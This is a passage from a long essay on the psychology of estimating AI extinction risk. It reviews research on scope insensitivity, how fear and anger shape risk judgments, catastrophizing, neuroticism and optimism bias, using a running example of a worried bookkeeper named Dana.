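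Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction on the British and American public. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and lowered 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Different groups read different versions of the outcomes. In each group, between 78% and 92% of people ranked the three outcomes as expected, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked only those people which gap was larger, and counted extinction as "uniquely bad" for anyone who chose the gap between 80% and 100%.

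| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

It is tempting to read the 23% as evidence of numbing, as if people could hardly feel the last 1.6 billion deaths after the first 6.4 billion. But some algebra shows that numbing isn't needed. Let *N* be the number of people alive, and suppose the future that extinction would destroy is worth as much as *F* present lives. Going from no catastrophe to 80% dead costs 0.8*N*. Going from 80% to 100% costs 0.2*N* + *F*, if we assume that the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would have recovered. Extinction is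 uniquely bad only when

*F* > 0.6*N*,

or about five billion lives. Someone who counts every death at full weight, and gives no weight to people who don't exist yet, should therefore choose the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead. Someone on the flattening curve would choose it too, so this task can't tell a numb person from a careful counter.

The zebra and sterilization results are evidence against numbness as the explanation. Schubert and colleagues included these versions because they expected people to feel less strongly about zebras dying, or about people being unable to have children, than about people dying. In both versions, more British participants found extinction uniquely bad than in the version where people die, although the sterilization result was not statistically significant in the American sample. The researchers conclude that strong feeling for the victims keeps people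 focused on the immediate deaths, and near-extinction causes almost as many of these as extinction does. If so, compassion is one reason people don't treat extinction as a special case.

People also seem to overlook the future until someone mentions it. Reminding participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived and none if it didn't roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, even though the reminder contained no new facts. Describing that future as wonderful raised the share again, but in a 2018 talk, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert called this a very strong manipulation and doubted that a milder one would do as much. He also suggested that people care less about extinction because they are pessimistic about the future. In the published study, people who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation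 of 0.51. On average, though, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present.

Schubert and colleagues gave the plain version to people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. These people may have chosen their cause because they held this view, or picked up the view from others working on the same cause.

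### A 5% chance that ranks sixth

The worse people think extinction would be, the more they should want done about it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of attitudes to extinction from any cause, some of which included AI among the examples. The data were collected between July 2022 and March 2024. In the first survey, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. The median in a Chinese sample was 15%, but each country had fewer than 200 participants, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before governments and society should give it the very highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

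Those thresholds are strikingly high. A 30% chance of extinction amounts to about 2.5 billion expected deaths among people now alive, not counting future people. Yet when asked only about extinction risk, 63% of the same American sample agreed that reducing it *should* be the very highest priority. The median respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing it.

Participants in another American sample ranked eight issues. Reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. Its rank varied more than that of any other issue, with some participants putting it near the top and many near the bottom.

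Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. Like asking about one child before twenty, this should make the size of extinction easier to notice. The city question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants divided limited resources between extinction risk and current problems such as health care and education, their preferences hardly changed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favoring the current problem) to +3 (strongly favoring extinction risk), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference well within chance.

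A further experiment, with 568 people, tested whether participants had never learned to multiply probability by harm. Half of them received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. One example described an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill so many people that precautions were worth their cost. Most trainees then solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method in the remaining questions. Their threshold for extinction was 20%, compared with 22% for people without training, and the two groups' priorities were almost identical.

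Although Coleman and colleagues had not set out to change estimates of the *probability* of extinction, their training lowered the median estimate from 12% to 5%. As a result, more of the trained participants thought extinction too unlikely to deserve top priority. The training may have made them think harder about the odds, or its examples may have made small probabilities seem more normal. Small and colleagues also had an unwelcome result when they taught people that donors favor identified victims over statistical ones. Their participants gave less to the identified victim and no more to statistical victims.

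### Numb, principled or unprepared

Numbness could explain why people's priorities did not change. Someone may accept that extinction is thousands of times worse than losing a city, and lower her stated threshold accordingly, without feeling any more strongly about it. If she sets her priorities by feeling, they will stay the same. But Coleman and colleagues did not measure emotion in these experiments, so this explanation is a guess.

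Many respondents may instead think that preventing extinction doesn't come first, because we owe much more to people who are alive and suffering now than to people who might never exist. Many philosophers defend some version of that view, and Schubert and colleagues' participants were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better. The view fits the answers to Parfit's question well, but it fits the ranking of extinction below law and order less well, because extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. At the median estimate of 5%, that is about 400 million expected deaths.

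A respondent could reply that priorities depend on what money can achieve. Hiring more nurses would certainly help someone, but nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk of extinction. In Coleman and colleagues' first survey, 92% of Americans said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction may not be worth a large budget. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine this possibility in enough detail to rule it out.

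People's answers are unstable, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains them better than numbness or principle does. Most people have probably never had a reason to decide how extinction compares with homelessness. Extinction is the top priority for most people when it appears alone, but it ranks sixth when it appears in a list. A four-sentence reminder about the future changes many people's judgment of how bad extinction is. In two experiments that Coleman and colleagues ran two months apart, participants compared extinction risk with current problems such as health care and education. On average, they leaned slightly toward extinction risk in the first (0.54 without the city comparison) and slightly toward the current problems in the second (−0.68 without training). This may be because participants in the first experiment had just been asked to imagine an event that would certainly kill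 everyone. Answers shouldn't vary this much with the order and wording of questions if people have a settled moral view or are uniformly numb.

### Numbness and the estimated probability

However strong it is, numbing affects how bad a catastrophe feels and how urgently people want to prevent it, but it need not lower *p*, the probability they assign to it. The respondents who ranked extinction below homelessness still gave it a median chance of several percent, close to the 6% median that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. Someone who feels little concern about extinction may therefore think it as likely as a worried specialist does.

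Numbness could still affect probability estimates indirectly. If Dana judges how likely a disaster is by how strongly she feels about it, and eight billion deaths feel only slightly worse to her than eight million, her feelings won't make extinction seem less likely than the smaller disaster. If extinction is in fact less likely, her estimate for it would be too high relative to her estimate for the smaller disaster. On the other hand, if extinction is so abstract that she feels nothing, she might conclude that there is no danger. None of these experiments measured both feeling and estimated probability, so they can't show whether either effect occurs.

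Insensitivity to large numbers can affect people who fear AI as well as those who dismiss its risks. A medical breakthrough that saved ten million lives would probably not feel a thousand times better than one that saved ten thousand. A person who fears AI may therefore underrate the harm of delaying such a breakthrough, for the same reason that an enthusiast may underrate what extinction would destroy.

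## Fear, anger and anxiety

People who call a high p(doom) emotional usually mean that fear produced it. They may be thinking of a passing fright, like Dana's when she read Hubinger's warning at lunch, or of an anxious temperament that makes her expect the worst whatever she reads. Psychologists study the two separately, and their work on passing emotions implies that some unpleasant emotions make danger seem smaller.

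### Why fear and anger should push in opposite directions

A bad mood makes many misfortunes seem more likely, as it did for the readers of sad newspaper articles. In *Beyond Valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) objected that unpleasant emotions differ too much for this to be a complete explanation. Their alternative, the appraisal-tendency account, starts from the idea that each emotion typically comes with a particular view of events. An angry person feels sure about what happened, holds somebody responsible, and believes she can still do something about it. A frightened person doesn't know what will happen and doubts she can control it.

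These views outlast the events that caused them. According to *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006), an emotion prepares a person to deal with a particular problem and shapes how she sees events until she has resolved it. Meanwhile, she sees unrelated matters the same way, usually without noticing. Suppose Dana quarrelled with her landlord over whether he would sell the building. If she came away afraid of losing her flat, she may also see the school budget, her knee and the future of AI as uncertain and out of her hands, whereas if she came away furious, they may all seem more manageable.

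An emotion should affect a judgment only if the judgment depends on something that the emotion colors. Estimates of risk depend on both certainty and control. Lerner and Tiedens connect these with the two main factors in people's ratings of hazards, since the unknown factor reflects uncertainty and the dread factor reflects lack of control. Frightened people should therefore give higher estimates of risk than angry people do. The account also covers pleasant emotions:

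| Emotion | Pleasant? | Typical sense of certainty and control | Expected effect on risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | No | Low | Higher |
| Anger | No | High | Lower |
| Happiness | Yes | High | Lower |
| Hope | Yes | Low | Higher, at least for ambiguous events |

Anger and hope help show whether an emotion's effect on estimates of risk depends only on whether the emotion is pleasant. If it did, anger would raise the estimates and hope would lower them.

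Lerner and Keltner first asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from causes such as strokes, brain cancer and floods. People prone to fear gave more pessimistic estimates than people prone to anger. Lerner and Keltner then ran four studies for *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In the largest, 601 people judged their chances of events such as having a heart attack at 50 or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful people were pessimistic, while angry people's estimates were more like those of happy people. In the last study, the researchers induced fear or anger instead of measuring temperament, and the angry participants were again more optimistic than the fearful ones.

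In that last study, people's sense of control also statistically accounted for the effect of the emotion on their estimates. Lerner and Tiedens later said certainty played the same role, but the original paper claimed this only for control. If control is the main mechanism, a frightened reader's estimate of AI risk should rise mainly because she feels that nobody can stop the machines, and less because she feels that nobody knows what will happen.

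### A national experiment after September 11

Most experiments on emotion use students and invented situations. For *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff studied how a representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 perceived a real danger in the autumn of 2001. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, the researchers first questioned people nine days after the September 11 attacks, through television sets connected to the internet. Eight weeks later, they showed a random half of the sample news coverage chosen to frighten them and the other half coverage chosen to anger them.

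The frightened half then gave higher estimates of the risk from terrorism, including their own risk of being hurt, and planned more precautions. The naturally occurring emotions that people reported followed the same pattern. Angry people were more optimistic but also more likely to favor aggressive policies.

One weakness is that the news coverage may have conveyed information as well as emotion, as a film about rogue machines would. But the coverage also affected people's estimates of everyday risks, such as catching the flu, which it presumably contained no information about. This is better evidence that the emotion itself affected their judgments of risk. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a contrasting result from a November 2001 survey of the same size. Living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was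 related to people's estimates of terror risks but not of routine risks. This pattern is expected if people respond to the facts of their situation, because living near a target is a reason to worry about terrorism in particular.

The experiment also lacked a control group. Half the sample saw frightening coverage and the other half saw infuriating coverage, so the comparison shows that the two emotions had different effects, but not how large each effect was.

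Men gave lower estimates of risk than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of that gap. Men's greater anger may have made them more optimistic, but the optimism could also have come first, because someone who already expects to be safe may find it easier to be angry than afraid.

### What the replication supported

Nearly 5,000 papers had cited *Fear, anger, and risk* by March 2022, but apparently nobody had published a direct replication. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated its first three studies with 780 Americans in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. They questioned the original results because some of the reported differences were significant only in one-sided tests, and because one study compared groups of people selected for scoring high on a single emotion, which discards much of the information in the scores. They instead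 measured everyone's proneness to each emotion on a continuous scale, and fixed their plan before collecting data. Their sample was large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.12.

Lu and colleagues had mixed results. They found the predicted pattern for optimism in general, for positive events, and for ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for people's willingness to take risks. The results for hope didn't match the account's predictions either, although a peer reviewer noted that Lu and colleagues had not tested whether their data ruled out a meaningful effect of hope. Chambers (2024) endorsed the work in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

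The replication gives little guidance about an AI catastrophe, because the account did well with ambiguous events but badly with negative ones, and an AI catastrophe is both. It is ambiguous because people disagree about how likely and how controllable it is, and it is about as negative as an event can be. Lu and colleagues also did not repeat the study that induced emotions, which they thought should wait for a controlled laboratory setting. Their results concern people who are often afraid or angry, so the claim about passing emotions still rests on the older experiments.

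The evidence on fear alone is broader. *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples with 9,544 participants. More fear went with higher estimates of risk and less risky choices. The average correlation was 0.22, which means the measures shared about 5% of their variation. Results varied a lot between studies. The average also combines experiments that induced fear with surveys that only measured it, and estimates of risk with choices, so it doesn't show that frightening someone raises their probability estimates by a particular amount.

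### Afraid of AI, angry at AI companies

Suppose two friends, Dana and Luis, read the same news about AI. Dana is afraid that AI will kill her daughter. Luis, an illustrator, is furious because companies trained image generators on his drawings without paying him. On the simplest reading of the appraisal account, her fear should raise her p(doom) and his anger should lower his, even though both dislike AI. Luis might still want tougher laws than Dana does. After September 11, anger was associated with both lower estimates of risk and support for more aggressive policies, so a person's support for a crackdown on AI companies is a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is.

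This prediction about Luis may be wrong. Lerner and Tiedens describe experiments in which angry people thought infuriating events, such as a used-car dealer knowingly selling them a bad car, were more likely than sad people did. Sad people gave higher estimates for sad events. So angry people don't expect everything to go well, though Lerner and Tiedens argue that they do expect to succeed themselves. For Luis, a catastrophe caused by greedy executives who ignored every warning would be infuriating. His anger could make that story more believable to him, while his sense of control makes him feel that people can still prevent it. The account doesn't establish which effect would be stronger.

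Anger may also affect which arguments persuade him. Lerner and Tiedens report another experiment, in which people considered a proposed increase in a city sales tax. Angry participants were more convinced by a warning about traffic delays, and sad participants by a warning about the suffering of infants with special needs. Coxon told CBS News that AI developers were "gambling with our lives," which gives an angry reader someone to blame. A warning that software might slip out of everyone's control, with no one to blame, should persuade frightened readers more than angry ones.

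Lerner and Keltner designed their account to explain how an emotion from one situation affects judgments about another, so it fits Dana's fear of losing her flat well. But her fear of AI probably comes partly from her belief that AI is uncontrollable, so using the fear to explain that belief would be circular. The fear and the belief could still reinforce each other. Lerner and Tiedens describe such a loop for anger, in which blaming someone makes people angrier and anger makes them blame more.

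A fair test would randomly assign people to feel fear, anger or neither about something other than AI, then ask for their p(doom), how controllable AI seems, and which policies they support. The studies of terrorism, illness and everyday misfortune justify running that test but can't replace it. If the effect exists, people may be able to limit it. *Beyond Valence* discusses evidence that people rely less on an emotion's usual appraisals when they become aware of how they are judging. Having a stake in the outcome seems to help less, because unrelated emotions affected decisions even when participants had real money to lose.

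### Catastrophizing and high estimates

A passing fright can explain why Dana's estimate of AI risk rose one afternoon. If the estimate stays high for years, her friends are more likely to blame her temperament and say she is catastrophizing.

Catastrophizing is the habit of jumping from a possible problem to the worst outcome it could lead to, and treating that outcome as likely and unbearable. Suppose the head teacher asks to see Dana, and she worries that there is a mistake in the accounts, that she will lose her job over it, and that she then won't be able to pay the rent. If each of these has a 30% chance given the one before, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Someone who catastrophizes pictures being evicted and feels as though it has already begun.

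The case for AI catastrophe can look like catastrophizing because it is also a chain of steps. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that companies build AI systems more capable than people, a 50% chance that they then lose control of them, and a 40% chance that this kills everyone. Her estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. She may be badly wrong about any of the three numbers, but she isn't catastrophizing, because she has considered how things might go well at each step and included those possibilities in her estimate.

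The number alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of thinking produced it, and neither is distress, since a careful reasoner may also lie awake over her conclusion. How the estimate changes with new evidence is more informative. If Dana learns that a safety technique works better than she thought, a careful estimate should come down a little. A person who catastrophizes tends to move on to another "what if" and keep the same number. Catastrophizing also tends to spread across subjects. If Dana expects ruin from the head teacher, the knee and the landlord as well as from AI, her friend has some reason to think that her temperament is raising all of these estimates.

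Therapists who treat catastrophizing usually also address the belief that the feared event would be unbearable. They ask an anxious client to imagine that the event has happened and to notice that she would cope. If she fears losing her job, she may realize that she would find other work and that her sister would take her in. People can often cope with losing a job, but no one could cope with human extinction, so a therapist who wants to correct an exaggerated fear of extinction can only question its probability. That takes some knowledge of AI.

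### Misfortunes to oneself and to everyone

In the 1980s, Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews found that anxious patients judged unpleasant events to be more likely than other people did, especially events that might happen to themselves. If anxiety mostly affects predictions about one's own life, it might have little influence on predictions about humanity.

The work on anger suggests a similar limit. Lerner and Tiedens conclude that anger makes people optimistic about themselves but not about what happens to others. For instance, they think it likely that the angry Bostonians who expected worse traffic also thought they were better than most people at getting around it. But the same paper lists Lerner and Keltner's first study, in which fear-prone and anger-prone people differed in their estimates of deaths across the United States, not of their own chances. So emotional dispositions seem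 to be related to some judgments about populations, although that result comes from a single study.

Extinction doesn't fit easily on either side of this distinction. If AI kills everyone within Dana's lifetime, it kills Dana, so her probability that AI will kill her can't be lower than her probability that it will kill everyone in that time. It can be higher, because a smaller disaster might kill her and spare most people. If anxiety raised only her sense of personal danger, she could attribute the increase to smaller disasters and leave her estimate for extinction unchanged. But people don't usually keep separate, consistent probabilities in their heads, and someone who feels that AI will kill her may not ask how many others would die.

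Researchers could test whether anxiety inflates people's sense of personal danger by asking anxious and calm people how likely they think AI disasters of the same size are in different places and times, such as one in a distant country this decade or one that kills everyone in the year 2200. If anxious people give higher estimates only for disasters that could reach them, anxiety is inflating their sense of personal danger. If they give higher estimates for all the disasters, they may have a gloomier view of the world, or they may have read more about AI.

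### Neuroticism and attitudes to AI

Studies of personality and AI mostly measure neuroticism, one of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. It is broader than trait anxiety, because people who score high on it are more easily upset and more prone to low moods as well as to worry.

The study that comes closest to p(doom) is Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. They surveyed 402 American residents in June 2023, before most of the rise in concern among young adults and long before the warnings of September 2026. A random half of the participants spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot before answering (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most participants disagreed with gloomy statements about AI. Those who were more neurotic or lonelier held less favorable views of AI's large-scale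 effects, while those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology held more favorable ones.

Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether they agreed with "p(doom)" statements, including "I worry that AI will take over the world," but despite the paper's title, they didn't ask anyone for a probability. Someone who worries about everything is likely to agree with that statement even if she thinks a takeover is very unlikely. So the link with neuroticism may partly reflect how readily people say they worry, whatever they expect to happen.

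Earlier surveys in Germany and China had found that neuroticism was the only Big Five trait consistently linked to negative attitudes to AI, and that the link was weak. Later work with 351 English-speaking adults recruited online examined the separate parts of neuroticism and found that proneness to sadness was the best predictor. It alone explained 3.7% of the variation in negative attitudes (a correlation of about 0.19), and was most closely linked to the attitude scale's statement that AI will destroy humankind. Proneness to fear and proneness to anger also went with negative attitudes, but less strongly. The link with anger doesn't fit the appraisal account well, since angry people are supposed to see less danger. But the scale also covered fear of AI and job losses, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone thinks catastrophe is likely.

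Even this weak link doesn't appear in every study. In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) predicted that more neurotic people would dislike AI, and tested this on 298 American adults. Neuroticism made no significant difference once they took account of age, gender and the other four traits. The Big Five together explained 8% of the variation in attitudes, and only agreeableness clearly mattered. Stein and colleagues think agreeable people may like AI because they trust others, including the people who build it. People more inclined to believe in conspiracies had more negative attitudes, which fits that explanation. The full set of predictors explained 14% of the variation.

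Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured attitudes. Stein and colleagues used a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm, while the surveys that found a link scored negative attitudes separately. An anxious person who is both impressed and frightened by AI would score high on a scale of fears but near the middle of the single scale.

If temperament explains about 4% of the variation, it may seem too weak to bother with, but some arithmetic shows that it could still matter to an individual. Suppose anxiety has a correlation of 0.2 with p(doom), that the whole correlation is causal, and that we measure p(doom) in log-odds, a scale on which going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 10% to 18%. The middle half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave estimates between 1% and 25%. If their log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation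 is

[ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.01/0.99)] / 1.35 ≈ 2.6.

A one-standard-deviation increase in anxiety would then raise a person's log-odds by 0.2 × 2.6 ≈ 0.52, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Someone who would otherwise have said 10% would say 16%.

Her anxiety would have changed her answer noticeably. But to get from 1% to 25% through anxiety alone, she would have to be almost seven standard deviations more anxious, which essentially never happens. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlation comes from attitude surveys of the public and the spread comes from specialists. Still, they suggest that when two specialists give estimates of 1% and 25%, a difference in anxiety is unlikely to be the main reason.

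### What therapists see

Therapists see worry about AI that questionnaires may miss. Jenny and Justin Matthews, therapists who treat anxiety in Minnesota, spoke to CBS News in September 2026. Justin Matthews described clients caught up in catastrophic thoughts and "what-if scenarios" who lose touch with their families and with what matters to them. Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, told The New York Times that such fears now come up regularly in her work, including among clients who don't work in technology, according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. The Week adds that distress over AI may be more intense for people who already have an anxiety disorder.

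These therapists know their clients well, but their observations can't show how common the problem is. Anxious people are more likely than others to see a therapist, and reporters look for therapists who have noticed something new. A client who worried about the climate in 2019 and a virus in 2020 may be anxious by temperament and have moved on to AI because it is in the news, without being any more anxious than before.

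Neither Jenny nor Justin Matthews treats concern about AI as a symptom in itself. Jenny Matthews called it reasonable and said it becomes a problem when it consumes a person's day. That standard is about how the client is living, so it could apply whether the client puts the risk at 0.1% or 50%.

Their advice also serves the client's well-being more than the accuracy of her beliefs. They recommend limiting how much she reads about AI. Justin Matthews would discourage research that starts from fear, but encourage a client who wants to learn how AI works and how it can improve her life. That may well help her sleep, but if she followed it strictly, she would read more about AI's benefits than its dangers, and her estimate of the risk might fall for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

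### Whether calm people are better judges

Everything so far seems to count against anxious people, but a correlation between anxiety and p(doom) doesn't show who is wrong. Suppose a person's estimate depends on her anxiety *A* according to

estimate = truth + *k*(*A* − *A*₀),

where *k* is the strength of the effect and *A*₀ is the level of anxiety at which people get the answer right. A survey can reveal *k* by comparing anxious people with calm ones. It can't reveal *A*₀, because nobody knows the true probability. If *A*₀ is the average level, very calm people underestimate the risk by as much as very anxious people overestimate it. If *A*₀ is higher than average, most people are too calm.

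Researchers can sometimes check whether people accurately judge their own risk of ordinary misfortunes. People who are chronically angry are more likely than others to have heart trouble, to divorce and to struggle at work. Yet Lerner and Tiedens report that angry people rate themselves as *less* likely than the average person to have these problems. Their sense of control makes them underestimate real dangers, so anger produces the same low estimates as calm. The fearless card players with brain damage made a similar mistake.

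Researchers can check estimates of heart attack risk by counting how many heart attacks occur among thousands of people, each with their own chance of having one. Estimates of terrorism risk in 2001 were harder to check. No attack on the scale of September 11 followed in the United States over the next year, so the frightened half of the sample may have been too pessimistic. But if the chance of such an attack had been 10%, a year without one was still the most likely result. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be even harder to check, because nobody would be left to compare them with what happened.

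Worry might also improve reasoning. Lerner and Tiedens describe an experiment in which worried participants paid more attention to the quality of an argument than angry participants did, and relied less on superficial cues. They attribute this to the uncertainty that comes with worry, since people who already feel certain have less reason to think carefully. The uncertainty that raises Dana's estimate may also lead her to check whether Hubinger has a good argument, unless she is too frightened to finish the article. The experiment compared worried people with angry ones, so it didn't show that worried people reason better than calm ones.

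The best available way to judge whether temperament is distorting a person's view of AI risk is to look at her record on other subjects. If Dana predicted disaster for each of the last six school budgets and all six balanced, her colleagues can reasonably lower her 15% estimate. If the head teacher predicted that all six budgets would be fine and three failed, they should raise his 1% estimate for the same reason.

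## Optimism bias

Many psychologists think that almost everyone, whatever their temperament, leans toward optimism. If they are right, cheerful, well-adjusted people will tend to underestimate the risk from AI, and worried people may see it more clearly. Researchers have argued for decades over whether this tendency exists, partly because "optimism bias" refers to at least three different things. Only some of these could affect a belief about extinction.

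### Three kinds of optimism

Comparative optimism means judging one's own risk to be lower than that of similar people. For example, Dana, a school bookkeeper, might think that 10% of school bookkeepers will lose their jobs to software within five years, but put her own chance at 4%. She may be right if she is unusually good at her job. But bookkeepers can't all be right if they generally put their own chance at 4% and their colleagues' at 10%.

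Absolute optimism means expecting something better than the facts warrant. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* gives the example of people who think they are more likely to win the lottery than the odds imply. If 30% of bookkeepers go on to lose their jobs, Dana's 10% was too optimistic, whatever she thought about her own prospects. A comparative optimist can still be too pessimistic in absolute terms. If Dana had said 40% for bookkeepers in general and 35% for herself, she would have rated her own risk as lower than other bookkeepers' but still higher than the actual 30%.

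The third kind is biased updating, in which a person revises her estimate more after good news than after equally surprising bad news. Over time, this tends to make her an absolute optimist, unless she started out very pessimistic.

None of these has to come from an emotional motive. Dana may simply know more about her own work than about other people's. Wishful thinking, in which wanting an outcome makes it seem more likely, is only one possible cause. Optimism also differs from pessimism aversion, the reluctance to consider bleak conclusions at all. It doesn't seem to be a fixed trait either. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* points out that people can be unrealistically optimistic about some events and pessimistic about others.

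### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Neil Weinstein made comparative optimism famous with *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how much their chances of experiencing each of 42 events differed from their classmates'. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones.

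Later studies usually ask people how likely a misfortune is to happen to them compared with the average person, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Any one person's risk can be below average, but the average of everyone's risks has to equal the average risk. If the mean answer is below zero, people seem to be underrating their own risk.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain why this inference fails, building on earlier work by Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn. Suppose that 5 in 100 people will get a disease, and that everyone already knows their own fate. The 95 who will stay healthy answer −1, slightly below average. The five who will fall ill answer +3, the highest number available. The mean is

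0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.80.

A psychologist would report optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. To balance the healthy people's answers, the five would have to answer +19.

Real people don't know whether they will get the disease, but the same distortion appears when they know something that makes their risk higher or lower than average, such as a family history of the disease or that they don't smoke. Small samples make the distortion worse because they often include too few of the minority who will get the disease. If 1 person in 100 will get it, about 60% of random samples of 50 people will include nobody who does.

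A further problem is that people tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose a disease strikes 5% of people, but everyone thinks the figure is 20%. They all take a test that is right 80% of the time, both for people who will fall ill and for people who won't. About 23% test positive and, reasoning correctly from the wrong starting figure, put their own risk at 50%. The other 77% put theirs at about 6%. The average estimate of personal risk is then 16%, which looks optimistic because it is below the 20% people assign to the average person, even though it is more than three times the true risk.

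Asking about good events can help separate real optimism from these statistical effects. An optimist should expect more than her share of all good things, including rare ones. If the statistical account is right, people should seem *pessimistic* about rare good events, because most correctly expect to miss out. Weinstein's good events included fairly common ones, such as living past 80. When Harris and colleagues asked about a wider range, people rated their chances of owning a home well above average (+1.28), but their chances of living past 90 below average (−0.45), according to the table in their *Correction* (2017). The pattern wasn't perfect, since people also thought having a gifted child was uncommon but rated their chances of it very slightly above average.

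Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the statistical effects and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. These results show that researchers can't use the standard comparison to distinguish a biased group from an unbiased one, though they don't prove that people are free of bias.

People fairly reliably rate their own risk as lower than other people's. Chan and Feldman (2020) repeated the comparative questions from Weinstein's *Why it won't happen to me* (1984) and found the same effect, at about 0.4 standard deviations, though it was weaker than in the original.

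### Good news and bad news

Tali Sharot and her colleagues approached optimism differently, by watching people change their minds. Their task works like this:

1. A participant reads a short description of a misfortune, such as card fraud, and estimates the chance that it will happen to her.
2. She then sees the average chance for someone like her.
3. After going through as many as 80 misfortunes, she estimates her chances again.
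4. The researchers count a trial as good news if the average was lower than her first estimate, and as bad news if it was higher.
5. They compare how far she moved toward the average after each kind of news.

Suppose Dana puts her chance of card fraud at 40%, learns that the average is 30%, and later says 32%. She also puts her chance of a serious fall at 20%, learns that the average is 30%, and later says 24%. She was wrong by ten points both times, but she moved eight points after the good news and only four after the bad news.

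Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, found this asymmetry among 56 people with few or no symptoms of depression. These participants changed their estimates by an average of 12.5 points after good news about misfortunes and 8.0 after bad news. Another 54 people, with fairly severe symptoms, changed theirs by 10.5 points after good news and 11.3 after bad. One typical piece of each kind of news about the same event would therefore leave a healthy person's estimate 4.5 points lower and a depressed person's 0.8 points higher. This was the first independent replication of the difference between depressed and healthy people, and the team included Punit Shah, a prominent critic of the research on biased updating.

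Depressed people's first estimates differed from the population averages by roughly 27 points, compared with 23 for the healthy group, so these figures don't suggest that depressed people see the world as it is. Neither figure measures accuracy exactly, because a person's real risk can differ from the average.

The results for good events were harder to interpret, and Hobbs and colleagues called them inconclusive. If healthy people favor good news, they should change their estimates more when they learn that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought than when they learn it is less likely. Healthy participants changed their estimates by 7.8 points after both kinds of news. However, the bad news differed from their first estimates by about 31 points and the good news by only 14, so relative to that difference, they changed their estimates more after good news. The results for depressed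 participants were similar.

Shah and other critics had raised a more basic objection. Suppose someone thinks that people like her have a 40% chance of being robbed, but that her own chance is 10%, perhaps because she rarely goes out at night. She then learns that the real average is 30%. This is good news for her, because the average is lower than she thought, but the researchers count it as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%. If she keeps the same ratio between her odds and other people's, she should lower her own estimate from 10% to about 6.7%. The task then records her as moving the wrong way after bad news, even though her reasoning is correct.

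Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that few trials have this problem. In two earlier studies, researchers had also asked participants to estimate the average person's risk and used those estimates to sort the news as good or bad, and the bias remained. In data from 32 people, Garrett and Sharot found that responses to bad news departed further from ideal reasoning than responses to good news did.

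The critics had also found that people updated pessimistically about good events, which would be strange for simple optimists. Garrett and Sharot objected to the choice of events because almost everyone will receive a present or attend a friend's birthday party at some point, so many estimates would have had no room to rise. The critics had also made up the averages for good events. Garrett and Sharot instead asked about everyday events in the coming month and based the averages on what 227 people said had happened to them in the past month. They reported optimistic updating about both good and bad events. Their result for good events conflicts with the equal movements that Hobbs and colleagues later observed.

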